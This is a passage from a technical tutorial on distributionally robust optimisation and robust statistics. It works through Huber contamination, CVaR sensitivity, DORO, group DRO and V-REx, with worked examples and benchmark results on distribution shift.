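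The rule that used records from similar conditions failed more often on average than the simpler robust rule, though it was generally cheaper. Using only similar records leaves less data. A non-robust rule that used only those records had between 2 and 18 of them, and failed 91 per cent of the time even when nothing changed between training and deployment.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

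Critics of robust optimisation often say it is over-conservative, and several of these results support them. DRO overstocked the ten stores when early stock was cheap and the guess was too high. In the portfolio problem, Gotoh and colleagues found that the usual practice of choosing a set with 90, 95 or 99 per cent confidence gave very conservative solutions. Those percentages describe how sure one is that the set contains the true distribution, but don't account for the performance given up for protection. Li and colleagues add that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction, so a larger set can mean giving up performance to protect against shifts unlike the one that occurs.

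Gotoh and colleagues propose choosing the radius by its effect on reward. They plot the average and variance of the reward on bootstrap samples for each degree of robustness, then choose a point where more robustness would lower the average too much. In their portfolio example, choosing by average reward alone would have selected no robustness and missed a reduction in variance that required little loss of average reward. The method gives a good estimate of how much average reward is lost to robustness if conditions stay the same, but it can't estimate the benefit after a lasting shift, because bootstrap samples contain only old data.

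Another reply is to use partial knowledge to remove implausible distributions from the set. The newsvendor who trusted the average got useful protection from a moment set and none from a much less specific Wasserstein set. But the extra paper raised costs by 0.26 if nothing changed and lowered them by 0.28 if the noise doubled, so it saved money on average only if the chance of doubling was about 48% or more. Partial knowledge can also be wrong, as it was for the investor who prepared for trouble in utilities but encountered it in mining.

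Whether a rule looks too cautious also depends on which costs one counts. Yang and colleagues applied their rules to anaesthetist staffing at ten hospital sites, with 159 days for training and 52 for testing. The ordinary rule left at least one site short of planned time on 9 test days, and the robust rule did so on 2. The robust plan budgeted 71 per cent more per day, mainly for time in reserve, but the estimated operating cost, which counts the hours that staff worked or sat idle, was almost the same, at \$20,941 a day against \$20,974. The robust plan would therefore look expensive only to a manager who has to pay for the reserve in advance rather than just for what is used.

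## Outliers in the training data and robust statistics

The robust rules described so far are meant for cases where the training data are accurate but deployment may differ from them. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that assume some of the data may be wrong and that deployment will resemble the clean part. Suppose a clerk at the courier firm logs a 70-minute trip on route A as 700 minutes. Robust statistical methods are designed to keep that entry from affecting the firm's choice, but a firm using DRO would plan for more trips like it.

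### Before and after the decision

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference by the order of events. In DRO, the decision comes first and the imagined opponent responds to it. In robust statistics, the errors entered the data before anyone decided anything, and deployment follows the clean distribution. Those errors can't respond to the decision, so the statistician can afford to look for a favourable correction of the data. The two problems are

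$$\text{DRO: }\min_h\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h;Z)],\qquad\text{robust statistics: }\min_h\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h;Z)].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a *rectification set*, which contains distributions the data might have had before the errors. DRO is therefore a *min-max* problem, and robust statistics is a *min-min* problem.

Blanchet and colleagues present the min-min formula as a natural strategy for the statistician. Its obvious weakness is that the records treated as errors depend partly on the model. If the firm allowed for errors in 10 per cent of route A's log, the most favourable correction would delete all ten slow trips, and the route would appear to take 30 minutes every time.

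### One wrong entry in five

The standard model of bad data comes from Huber's 1964 paper. In *Huber contamination*, the data come from

$$\bar P=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution, $H$ can be anything, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad records. A stronger version lets an adversary inspect the clean records and replace up to a share $\varepsilon$ of them.

Suppose five trips took 34, 35, 36, 37 and 38 minutes, and the clerk typed the last as 380. The mean is the estimate with the lowest squared error, and the median is the one with the lowest absolute error. Huber's estimator is a compromise that uses the loss

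$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12t^2 & |t|<k\\ k|t|-\tfrac12k^2 & |t|\ge k\end{cases}$$

for an error of $t$. Beyond $k$ the loss grows in a straight line, so a distant record pulls on the estimate with a force of $k$ however distant it is. With $k=3$, the estimate $m$ for the corrupted log solves

$$(34-m)+(35-m)+(36-m)+(37-m)+3=0,$$

which gives 36.25. The mean of the same log is 104.4.

| Estimate | Correct log | 38 typed as 380 | 37 also typed as 370 |
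|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36 | 104.4 | 171 |
| Median | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Huber's estimator, $k=3$ | 36 | 36.25 | 37 |
| Mean after deleting the worst-fitting record | 35.5 or 36.5 | 35.5 | 118.75 |
| Lowest squared error on the worst-fitting record | 36 | 207 | 207 |

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of corrupted records that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is $1/n$ for the mean, or one record in five here, and three in five for the median and Huber's estimator. Deleting one record protects against one corrupted record but not two.

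The last two rows show a min-min rule and a min-max rule applied to the same data. The min-min rule leaves out the record that fits worst. The min-max rule minimizes only the largest squared error, which is the CVaR of the squared error with $\alpha=0.2$. Its estimate of 207 minutes is about 170 minutes away from every trip in the corrupted log.

The median is also a min-min estimator, by a result of Jiang and Xie that Blanchet and colleagues recount. Choose both the estimate $m$ and a set of positive weights $w_i$ to minimise

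$$\sum_i w_i(m-x_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\frac{1}{w_i}=n^2.$$

For a fixed $m$, the lowest attainable value is $\big(\frac1n\sum_i|m-x_i|\big)^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is attained when the weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|m-x_i|$. The median minimises the sum of those distances, so it solves the whole problem. At $m=36$, the entry of 380 has 1/344 of the weight of the entry of 37. By contrast, a record's weight increases with its loss under the chi-square ball described earlier.

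A rectification set can also allow records to be moved instead of reweighted. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty for movement that rises more slowly as the distance grows. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, moving one record by 100 units adds 10, while moving 100 records by one unit each adds 100. The correction with the smallest penalty then moves a few outliers a long way and leaves the other records alone. With the square of the distance, those penalties are 10,000 and 100, and the method pulls good and bad records towards each other. On surfaces fitted to option prices, a penalty of the square-root kind produced fits 30.4 per cent smoother than the baselines, with percentage errors 6.3 per cent lower on average.

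### Opposite ends of the same set

The conflict between the two aims is clearest when both use the same set of distributions. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of distributions that could remain after deleting a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. The highest average loss over this set comes from deleting the lowest losses and equals CVaR with $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$. The lowest average comes from deleting the highest losses, as a trimmed estimator does. For route A with $\varepsilon=0.1$, CVaR is 34.4 minutes and the trimmed average is 30 minutes.

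The appropriate end of the set depends on whether the extreme records are real, which the firm usually can't tell from the log. With the 700-minute entry, route A averages 40.3 minutes, so the firm chooses route B, which averages 36. If the entry is a typing error, route A's true average is 34, and choosing B has a regret of 2 minutes. If the firm deletes the entry, it chooses route A. But the van may have broken down for most of a day, and if that happens on one trip in 100, choosing A has a regret of 4.3 minutes. Asking the driver whether the entry is correct would be more useful here than either method.

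Trimming also changes what the firm is estimating. The median trip on route A takes 30 minutes, and it would still take 30 if 45 per cent of trips took 70 minutes, although the mean would then be 48. When losses are skewed, an estimator that resists outliers can therefore miss genuine risk. The choice between the median and the mean matters only for accuracy when the noise is symmetric, because the two are then equal.

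### How far one record moves a risk estimate

The *influence function* measures an estimate's sensitivity to a small amount of contamination at a single value $z$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\delta_z\big)-T(P)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $T$ is the estimate as a function of the distribution and $\delta_z$ puts all probability on $z$. For a large sample, this is roughly the effect of adding one record at $z$, multiplied by the number of records. The mean has influence $z-\mu$, which grows without limit. The median's influence is bounded, and so is that of Huber's estimator. For CVaR, the influence of a loss beyond the quantile $q_{1-\alpha}$ grows at a rate of $1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.1$ one bad record matters ten times as much as it does for the mean.

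The typing error in route A's log has this effect on the objectives discussed earlier:

| Quantity, in minutes | Correct log | One 70 typed as 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 | 30 |
| 95th percentile | 70 | 70 |
| Mean | 34 | 40.3 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 70 | 133 |
| Mean plus 0.02 times the variance | 36.9 | 130.8 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta=0.1$ | 48.5 | 654 |

Banks have long measured risk by a percentile of losses, called *value-at-risk*, and regulators have debated replacing it with CVaR, also called *expected shortfall*. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) showed that CVaR is less robust than value-at-risk when a bank estimates both directly from past losses. They found a general conflict between robustness and *subadditivity*, the requirement that the risk of two positions combined never exceeds the sum of their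 separate risks. CVaR satisfies this requirement, but value-at-risk can violate it.

Cont and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the estimation method as well as the risk measure. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) describes how they compared three estimates of expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level. The estimate taken directly from past losses was much more sensitive than those based on a fitted normal or Laplace distribution. Fitting a distribution reduces the effect of a single extreme loss, but the estimate then depends on whether the bank chose the right distribution for the tail.

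The conflict extends beyond CVaR. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to a loss of $\kappa$ raises CVaR to at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P)+\varepsilon\kappa,$$

because CVaR is a concave function of the distribution. However small $\varepsilon$ is, a large enough $\kappa$ moves the result by any amount. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) applies this argument to every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses, given a technical condition on the probability space.

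That result is less damaging to CVaR than it sounds, because the ordinary mean fails the same test, and a measure that never reacted to extreme losses would be of little use to someone worried about them. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) argues against dividing risk measures into robust and non-robust ones, and proposes an index that measures robustness on a continuous scale. A higher degree of robustness means less sensitivity to the tail.

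The ranking can reverse when someone *optimises* a risk measure instead of reporting it. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that, in many simple problems, minimising value-at-risk generally leads to non-robust decisions and minimising expected shortfall (CVaR) to robust ones. For example, a contract might gain 1 with probability 0.96 and lose 100 otherwise. Its 95th-percentile loss is a gain of 1, so someone minimising value-at-risk would sign. If the chance of the large loss is really 6 per cent instead of 4, the 95th-percentile loss is 100. CVaR for the worst 5 per cent changes only from 79.8 to 100, and someone minimising it would have rejected the contract even at the 4 per cent estimate.

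### Discarding the highest losses first

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same conflict when they trained models with DRO. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied *subpopulation shift*, in which a model trained on a whole population must work for each group within it. They trained without group labels, so they used CVaR and chi-square DRO to put more weight on examples with high loss.

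On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, both DRO methods had lower accuracy than ERM. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training, while their losses fell steadily. To find out whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ERM model, removed the 200 training records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. DRO trained on the remaining records was accurate and stable. They then flipped 20 per cent of the labels in the cleaned data. This barely affected ERM, but both DRO methods again became much less accurate and much less stable.

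The label test is the better evidence because the flipped labels were certainly wrong. Removing the records that ERM fits worst may also remove valid records of people who are hard to predict, and that alone would make the remaining data easier for DRO to fit.

Their remedy, DORO, combines both kinds of robustness. For each batch of training records, it sorts the losses, discards the highest fraction $\varepsilon$, and applies DRO to the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it would discard the 700-minute trip from route A's log and average the worst tenth of the other 99 trips, which gives 66.4 minutes. It would give the same answer for the correct log, because it would discard a 70-minute trip instead.

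Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, the celebrity photographs described earlier, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Each cell below shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Reoffending | Blond hair | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
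| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons with DRO, though some gains were within the margin of error. The clearest improvement was for CVaR on the photographs, where average accuracy also rose by 10 points. Average accuracy fell slightly for chi-square DRO on the photographs. DORO also made training on the photographs steadier. The standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

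Zhai and colleagues selected the models behind these figures using group labels in the validation data. They found no satisfactory way to select a model without such labels, although DORO was meant for settings where they are unavailable.

The algorithm may also discard photographs of the people it should protect. The smallest group in the photographs made up about 0.8 per cent of the data, and the best $\varepsilon$ in one series of tests was 0.5 per cent. Worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$ increased, which would happen if the algorithm discarded mostly errors at first and then more and more genuine cases.

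The theory gives little reassurance for such a small group. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma$ bounds the root mean square loss on clean data. With $\alpha=0.008$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, this is about $27\sigma$. No group of that size could have an average loss above about $11\sigma$ anyway, because its losses would push the overall root mean square past $\sigma$.

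### Contamination after training

Chen and colleagues apply Huber's model to deployment instead of training. They assume that the training records are clean, but that a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment cases could come from any distribution at all. The worst-case average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[L]+\varepsilon\sup L,$$

where $\sup L$ is the largest possible loss. If route A's trips can take at most 106 minutes and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the worst case is 35.4 minutes. Unlike CVaR, this objective gives weight to losses that never occurred in training. The total variation set described earlier also lets the opponent delete low losses, which raises the worst case here to 35.5 minutes.

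If losses have no upper limit, however, the worst case is infinite for every decision, so the objective can't rank decisions. Chen and colleagues therefore use part of the data to choose the shape of a bounded region, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and the rest to choose its size. The opponent may put the contamination anywhere inside this *bulk set*, and a separate bound covers the cases outside it.

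The share of the distribution that the region provably covers depends on the number of records used to choose its size. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed coverage is at most 86 per cent of cases with 100 records and 98.6 per cent with 10,000. Chen and colleagues report competitive trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and shorter solving times than classical DRO, in tests on stock ordering with heavy-tailed demand, house prices in different regions and comments about different demographic groups. The method still depends on old data. Its objective includes no loss from outside the bulk set, so a bridge closure that led to trips well outside the recorded range would affect the separate bound but not the firm's choice.

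### Heavy tails in training, normal noise in deployment

A risk-averse objective can sometimes serve the same purpose as robust statistics. In *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, Fang, Chen and Liu (2026) simulated a trial of two treatments where the better one depended on the patient's characteristics. Their method first estimates the full distribution of outcomes for each treatment and type of patient, then picks the treatment with either the better average or the better CVaR, here the average of the lowest outcomes.

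In one experiment, the training data covered 200 patients with 20 characteristics each. The noise in their outcomes was normal 70 per cent of the time and lognormal the other 30 per cent. The lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so a few patients had extraordinarily good results for no reason connected with their treatment. The noise in the test data was purely normal. (Average outcomes therefore fell after training, but equally for both treatments.)

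Rules based on CVaR did substantially better than the rule based on the average. In the worst quarter of test cases, the best possible rule averaged −0.016, and the CVaR rule targeting that quarter averaged −0.114. An older method that searches directly for the rule with the best CVaR scored between −0.594 and −0.497. Its most risk-averse version did worst, probably because it relied on the fewest records. So the gain didn't come from risk aversion in general.

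CVaR's sensitivity to outliers depends on which tail they are in. Suppose ten patients have outcomes from 1 to 10, and CVaR is the average of the worst two. If the best outcome were 100 instead of 10, the mean would rise from 5.5 to 14.5, but CVaR would stay at 1.5. For rewards with a long upper tail, CVaR therefore discards the outliers just as a trimmed estimator would. If the worst outcome were −89 instead of 1, the mean would fall by 9 and CVaR by 45, so CVaR would be more fragile than the mean.

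Two other experiments, with 1,000 patients and 10 characteristics, used the same kind of noise in training and testing. The table shows how often each rule picked the wrong treatment, for two ways of estimating the outcome distribution.

| Noise and estimator | Rule based on the average | CVaR, worst quarter | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, kernel | 9.6% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal, random forest | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
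| Lognormal, kernel | 41.6% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Lognormal, random forest | 37.2% | 11.4% | 11.8% |

In these experiments, the noise was the same for both treatments, so the treatment with the better average always had the better CVaR too. The rules differed only in how accurately they identified the better treatment. The rule based on the average was the most accurate with normal noise, because it used all the outcomes instead of only the worst, but it was not much better than chance with lognormal noise.

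That also indicates what would happen if the heavy tails appeared only in deployment. After training on normal noise, the rule based on the average would pick the right treatment slightly more often than CVaR, and it would keep that advantage as long as the new noise affected both treatments equally. The training data would contain no outliers for CVaR to ignore, and CVaR can't protect patients from a tail that is missing from those data.

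A rule fitted to training data can favour the wrong treatment if only one treatment becomes riskier in deployment. Suppose treatment A has an average outcome of 1 and treatment B of 0.5, both with normal noise of standard deviation 1. CVaR, taken here as the average over the worst tenth of cases, is −0.75 for A and −1.25 for B, so both the mean and CVaR favour A. If the standard deviation under A triples in deployment, its CVaR falls to −4.3, while B's stays at −1.25. A patient who fears a bad outcome would then be better off with B, but neither rule could have detected this from the training data. If a few patients on A had already had very bad outcomes during the trial, CVaR would have given them extra weight, whereas a trimmed estimator might have discarded them as errors.

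## Tests on prediction models

Robust training has a mixed record on real prediction tasks. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues released a larger version of their study of shifts in tabular data. The new version covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of training and target populations, and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Y|X-shifts were again the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and its settings than on the ambiguity set or its radius.

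### Robust training on census data

In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk given between the two versions of the study, Namkoong described an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The type of model affected accuracy on a new state the most, and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, were far ahead. The effect of the ambiguity set differed between predictions of income and of health insurance. DRO was unreliable even on the state where each model did worst, although it is designed to improve worst-case performance.

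Part of the explanation is that DRO trained the models on worst-case distributions that differed from the populations they were tested on. Namkoong computed the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California and found that it didn't match any of the real targets. Tree ensembles trained on a worst case from a Kullback–Leibler ball did perform better in the worst of the 50 states when predicting insurance, but their overall accuracy across the states fell a lot.

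Accuracy on the training population is also a poor guide to which model to use after a Y|X-shift. The 2023 version of the study tested 22 methods with 200 settings each. For a shift from younger to older Californians, accuracy on the training population explained 84 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the target. It explained only 19 per cent for a shift from California to Puerto Rico, where most of the drop in accuracy came from a Y|X-shift.

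Much of that drop came from a missing variable. The California model included no information about language, which matters more for pay in Puerto Rico than in California. Adding a variable for English ability raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4 to 79.7 per cent and reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

These attributions come from a method that *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced. The method first builds a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. It then splits the rise in average loss into three parts:

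$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\mathbb{E}_P[L]={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P(X)]\big)\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P(X)]\big)\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q(X)]\big),\end{aligned}$$

where $L_P(X)$ and $L_Q(X)$ are the average losses at input $X$ in training and in the target. The first and last parts change the inputs and keep the loss at each input the same, so they measure X-shift. The middle part compares the two populations on the same inputs, so it measures Y|X-shift.

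Some of the middle part may be unavoidable. Suppose 90 per cent of people with the same census entry earn over \$50,000 in one state and 70 per cent do in another. Predicting "over \$50,000" is the best choice in both states, but its error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The method attributes the whole rise to Y|X-shift, even though the regret is zero. Natural shifts combine many changes, including changes in noise, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that better training would have helped.

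### TableShift and other tabular tests

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as medicine, education and lending. The methods included CVaR and chi-square DRO, group DRO, and several designed for entirely new environments. None consistently outperformed the ordinary baselines, even though the choice of tasks, if anything, worked against the baselines. Gardner and colleagues only included tasks on which the performance of well-tuned baselines changed significantly after the shift.

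The robust methods sometimes had a smaller *shift gap*, the difference between accuracy before and after the shift, but in those cases they were less accurate before the shift. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A model whose accuracy falls from 75 to 73 per cent has a smaller gap than one whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

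Gardner and colleagues also found a strong linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift, with a correlation of 0.81. This TableShift figure pools 15 tasks, some much easier than others, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak relationship between California and Puerto Rico in the census study, which compared models on a single task. A firm choosing a model for one task can't rely on the pooled relationship.

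Causal methods, which look for relationships that hold in every domain, have done no better on tabular data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no practical way to use these methods to improve performance in new domains on the datasets it examined. It argues that real tabular data are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions.

Wasserstein DRO did better in one set of regression tests. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), it reduced squared-error loss by about 10 per cent on perturbed test data, at every shift probability from 0 to 0.25. It reduced the loss by about as much on test data with no shift. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from less overfitting, as expected of the small ambiguity sets discussed earlier, rather than from protection against the shift.

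### Why divergence DRO can return the ERM classifier

For some classification losses, DRO with a divergence ball gives exactly the same classifier as ERM. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let $e$ be the error rate in training. The standard deviation of this loss is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so the worst-case error rate in a chi-square ball of radius $r$ is

$$e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)},$$

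until it reaches 1. This increases with $e$. At $r=1$, a classifier with a 10 per cent error rate has a worst case of 40 per cent, and one with a 12 per cent error rate has a worst case of about 44 per cent. The classifier that is best on the training data is therefore also best in the worst case. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that DRO with f-divergences ends up with the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, and calls this result too pessimistic for a method intended for shifts.

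In practice, most classifiers are trained with a smoother loss. The *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With this loss, DRO can change the probabilities but still leave every label the same. For example, suppose that a share $p$ of cases with a certain input are positive, and that the model predicts a probability $q$. Minimising entropic risk means minimising

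$$p\,q^{-\theta}+(1-p)(1-q)^{-\theta}$$

at each input, if the model is flexible enough to treat every input separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/(1+\theta)}.$$

When 80 per cent of cases are positive, a model trained with ERM predicts an 80 per cent chance of a positive. With entropic risk, the prediction drops to 67 per cent at $\theta=1$ and 59 per cent at $\theta=3$, but never below 50 per cent. A classifier that picks the more likely label therefore gives the same answer at every $\theta$.

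This equivalence has limits. A lender that approves loans only when the predicted probability of repayment is at least 75 per cent would approve this applicant under ERM and refuse under entropic risk. A simple model, such as a linear one, can't adjust its prediction for each input separately, so DRO may change its labels by moving errors from one part of the data to another. The argument also doesn't apply when the opponent can change only the proportions of whole groups, as in group DRO.

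### When a model fits every training record

Large neural networks can often fit every training record. All the losses are then close to zero, so giving some records more weight has little effect, even if the network does badly on new cases similar to those records.

A small linear model can show how this happens. It is trained on ten photographs of waterbirds, nine on water and one on land, and should give each a score of 1. Every photograph has a value of 1 for the bird's shape and 2 for a water background or −2 for a land background. Each also has a unique detail, such as an oddly placed branch, with a value of 3. The score is a weighted sum of these values, and a positive score means "waterbird". Photographs of landbirds would have the same values with opposite signs and a target score of −1, so we can leave them out.

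Training starts with all weights at zero and reduces the squared error by gradient descent. The trained model gives shape a weight of 0.35 and background a weight of 0.21. A new waterbird on water, without any of the private details, scores $0.35+2\times0.21$, or about 0.77. A new waterbird on land scores about −0.08, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The model still gives the training photograph of a waterbird on land a perfect score, because it has learned a large weight for that photograph's private detail.

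Reweighting the photographs does not change the final model. Each training step adds some multiple of each photograph's values to the model's weights, so the final weights are always a combination of the ten photographs. Only one such combination fits all ten exactly. Giving the land photograph more weight only makes the model fit it sooner.

Weights matter if something stops the model from fitting perfectly. The strong penalty in the table adds three times the sum of squared model weights to the average squared error.

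| Training method | Score, new waterbird on water | Score, new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, any positive weights on the photographs | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Strong penalty, equal weight on each photograph | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Strong penalty, group DRO | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Strong penalty, half the total weight on the land photograph | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Exact fit after discarding eight water photographs | 0.18 | 0.18 |

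The penalty makes ERM worse for birds on land, because fitting the one rare photograph would now increase the penalty by more than it reduces the average loss. Giving that photograph half the total weight corrects the mistake. Group DRO gives it too little weight, only enough to equalise the two groups' *training* losses. The private detail makes the land photograph easy to fit, so its training loss understates the loss on new birds. Discarding most of the water photographs works even with an exact fit, because background no longer predicts the label.

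Zhai and colleagues, who developed DORO, proved a general version of this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). For sufficiently wide networks, methods that reweight training records, including many that adjust the weights during training, end up close to the ERM solution. A small regularization penalty doesn't help if the network can still fit nearly all the training data.

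### Group DRO with known groups

The strongest results for robust training come from group DRO with correct group labels and strong regularisation (a large penalty or another limit on how closely the model fits the training data). Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training photographs, only 56 showed waterbirds on land.

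| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, weak penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, weak penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With the weak penalty, both methods fitted the training photographs perfectly in every group, so accuracy differed between groups only on new photographs. The strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy under ERM and increased it under group DRO, as expected from the example above. Group DRO did better than ERM even with the weak penalty, so in practice the two methods don't always produce the same model. Sagawa and colleagues then added an amount to each group's loss that was larger for smaller groups, to correct for small groups being easier to memorise. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent.

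Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later tested two simpler methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One discards records until every group is the same size, and the other samples small groups more often. They did about as well as group DRO and other leading methods on the common benchmarks, and they were faster to train. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

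Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM, then retrained only its last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to about 93 per cent. The ERM network must therefore have already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

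Group DRO and balancing both depend on the groups in deployment resembling groups in training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. When the task was to recognise toxic online comments, including comments that mention particular demographic groups, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. When the task was to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, group DRO scored 68.4 per cent against 70.3 for ERM. Newer models have since beaten all these scores, but the difference between a known group and a new hospital remains relevant.

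### Variance across examples and environments

An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a method called V-REx for models that will be used in new environments. If $R_e(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ in training environment $e$, V-REx minimises

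$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(h)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(h),\dots,R_m(h)\big).$$

V-REx resembles the mean-variance objective, but it penalises variance between the average losses of whole environments rather than between the losses of individual cases. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 or 2, with equal probability, in each of two environments, while model B always has a loss of 0.8 in the first environment and 1.4 in the second. The mean-variance objective gives A the larger variance penalty, because A's losses vary more from case to case. V-REx gives a variance penalty only to B, because A's average loss is 1 in both environments.

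| Model | Average loss, environment 1 | Average loss, environment 2 | Variance across cases | Variance across environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The mean-variance objective ranks model B higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11, while V-REx ranks model A higher at every $\beta$. Someone who wants to avoid unpredictable losses would therefore choose a different model from the same data than someone who wants a model that works equally well everywhere.

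V-REx is also meant to prepare for conditions more extreme than any in training. Group DRO considers mixtures of the training environments, so its worst case for model B is 1.4. Krueger and colleagues also allow the weight on an environment to be negative. If the weights must add up to 1 and can go as low as $-c$, the worst case becomes

$$(1+mc)\max_e R_e-c\sum_e R_e.$$

With $c=1$, model B's worst-case loss is 2.0. This is the loss it would have if whatever raised its loss from 0.8 to 1.4 raised it by another 0.6. Model A's worst-case loss stays at 1.0 because its loss didn't change between the environments. V-REx replaces this maximum with a variance penalty, which is smoother and still favours models with equal losses across environments.

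The argument works only if deployment differs from training in the same way that the training environments differ from one another. If the training hospitals differ in their scanners but the new hospital differs in its patients, equal losses across the training hospitals are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the new one.

V-REx also has the same problem with negative weights as the mean-variance objective. For model B, it gives environment 1 a factor of $1-0.3\beta$, which is negative once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.3. The objective then improves if the model gets *worse* in that environment.

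The trouble is greatest when environments have different amounts of noise. In the earlier example from Agarwal and Zhang, a guess of 0.3 had losses of 0.04 on the steady source and 0.29 on the coin, and a guess of 0.6 had losses of 0.25 and 0.26. V-REx picks 0.6 over 0.3 once $\beta$ exceeds about 11.5, which makes the losses nearly equal by raising the loss on the steady source while barely lowering it on the coin. A difference in noise can therefore lead V-REx to a bad prediction even if the right prediction is the same in every environment.

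### V-REx on DomainBed

V-REx did well in its original demonstration, on a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75 per cent accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images, depending on the training environment, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. ERM relied on colour and got about 17 per cent of the test images right. V-REx got about 69 per cent right, because only colour varied in usefulness between the training environments.

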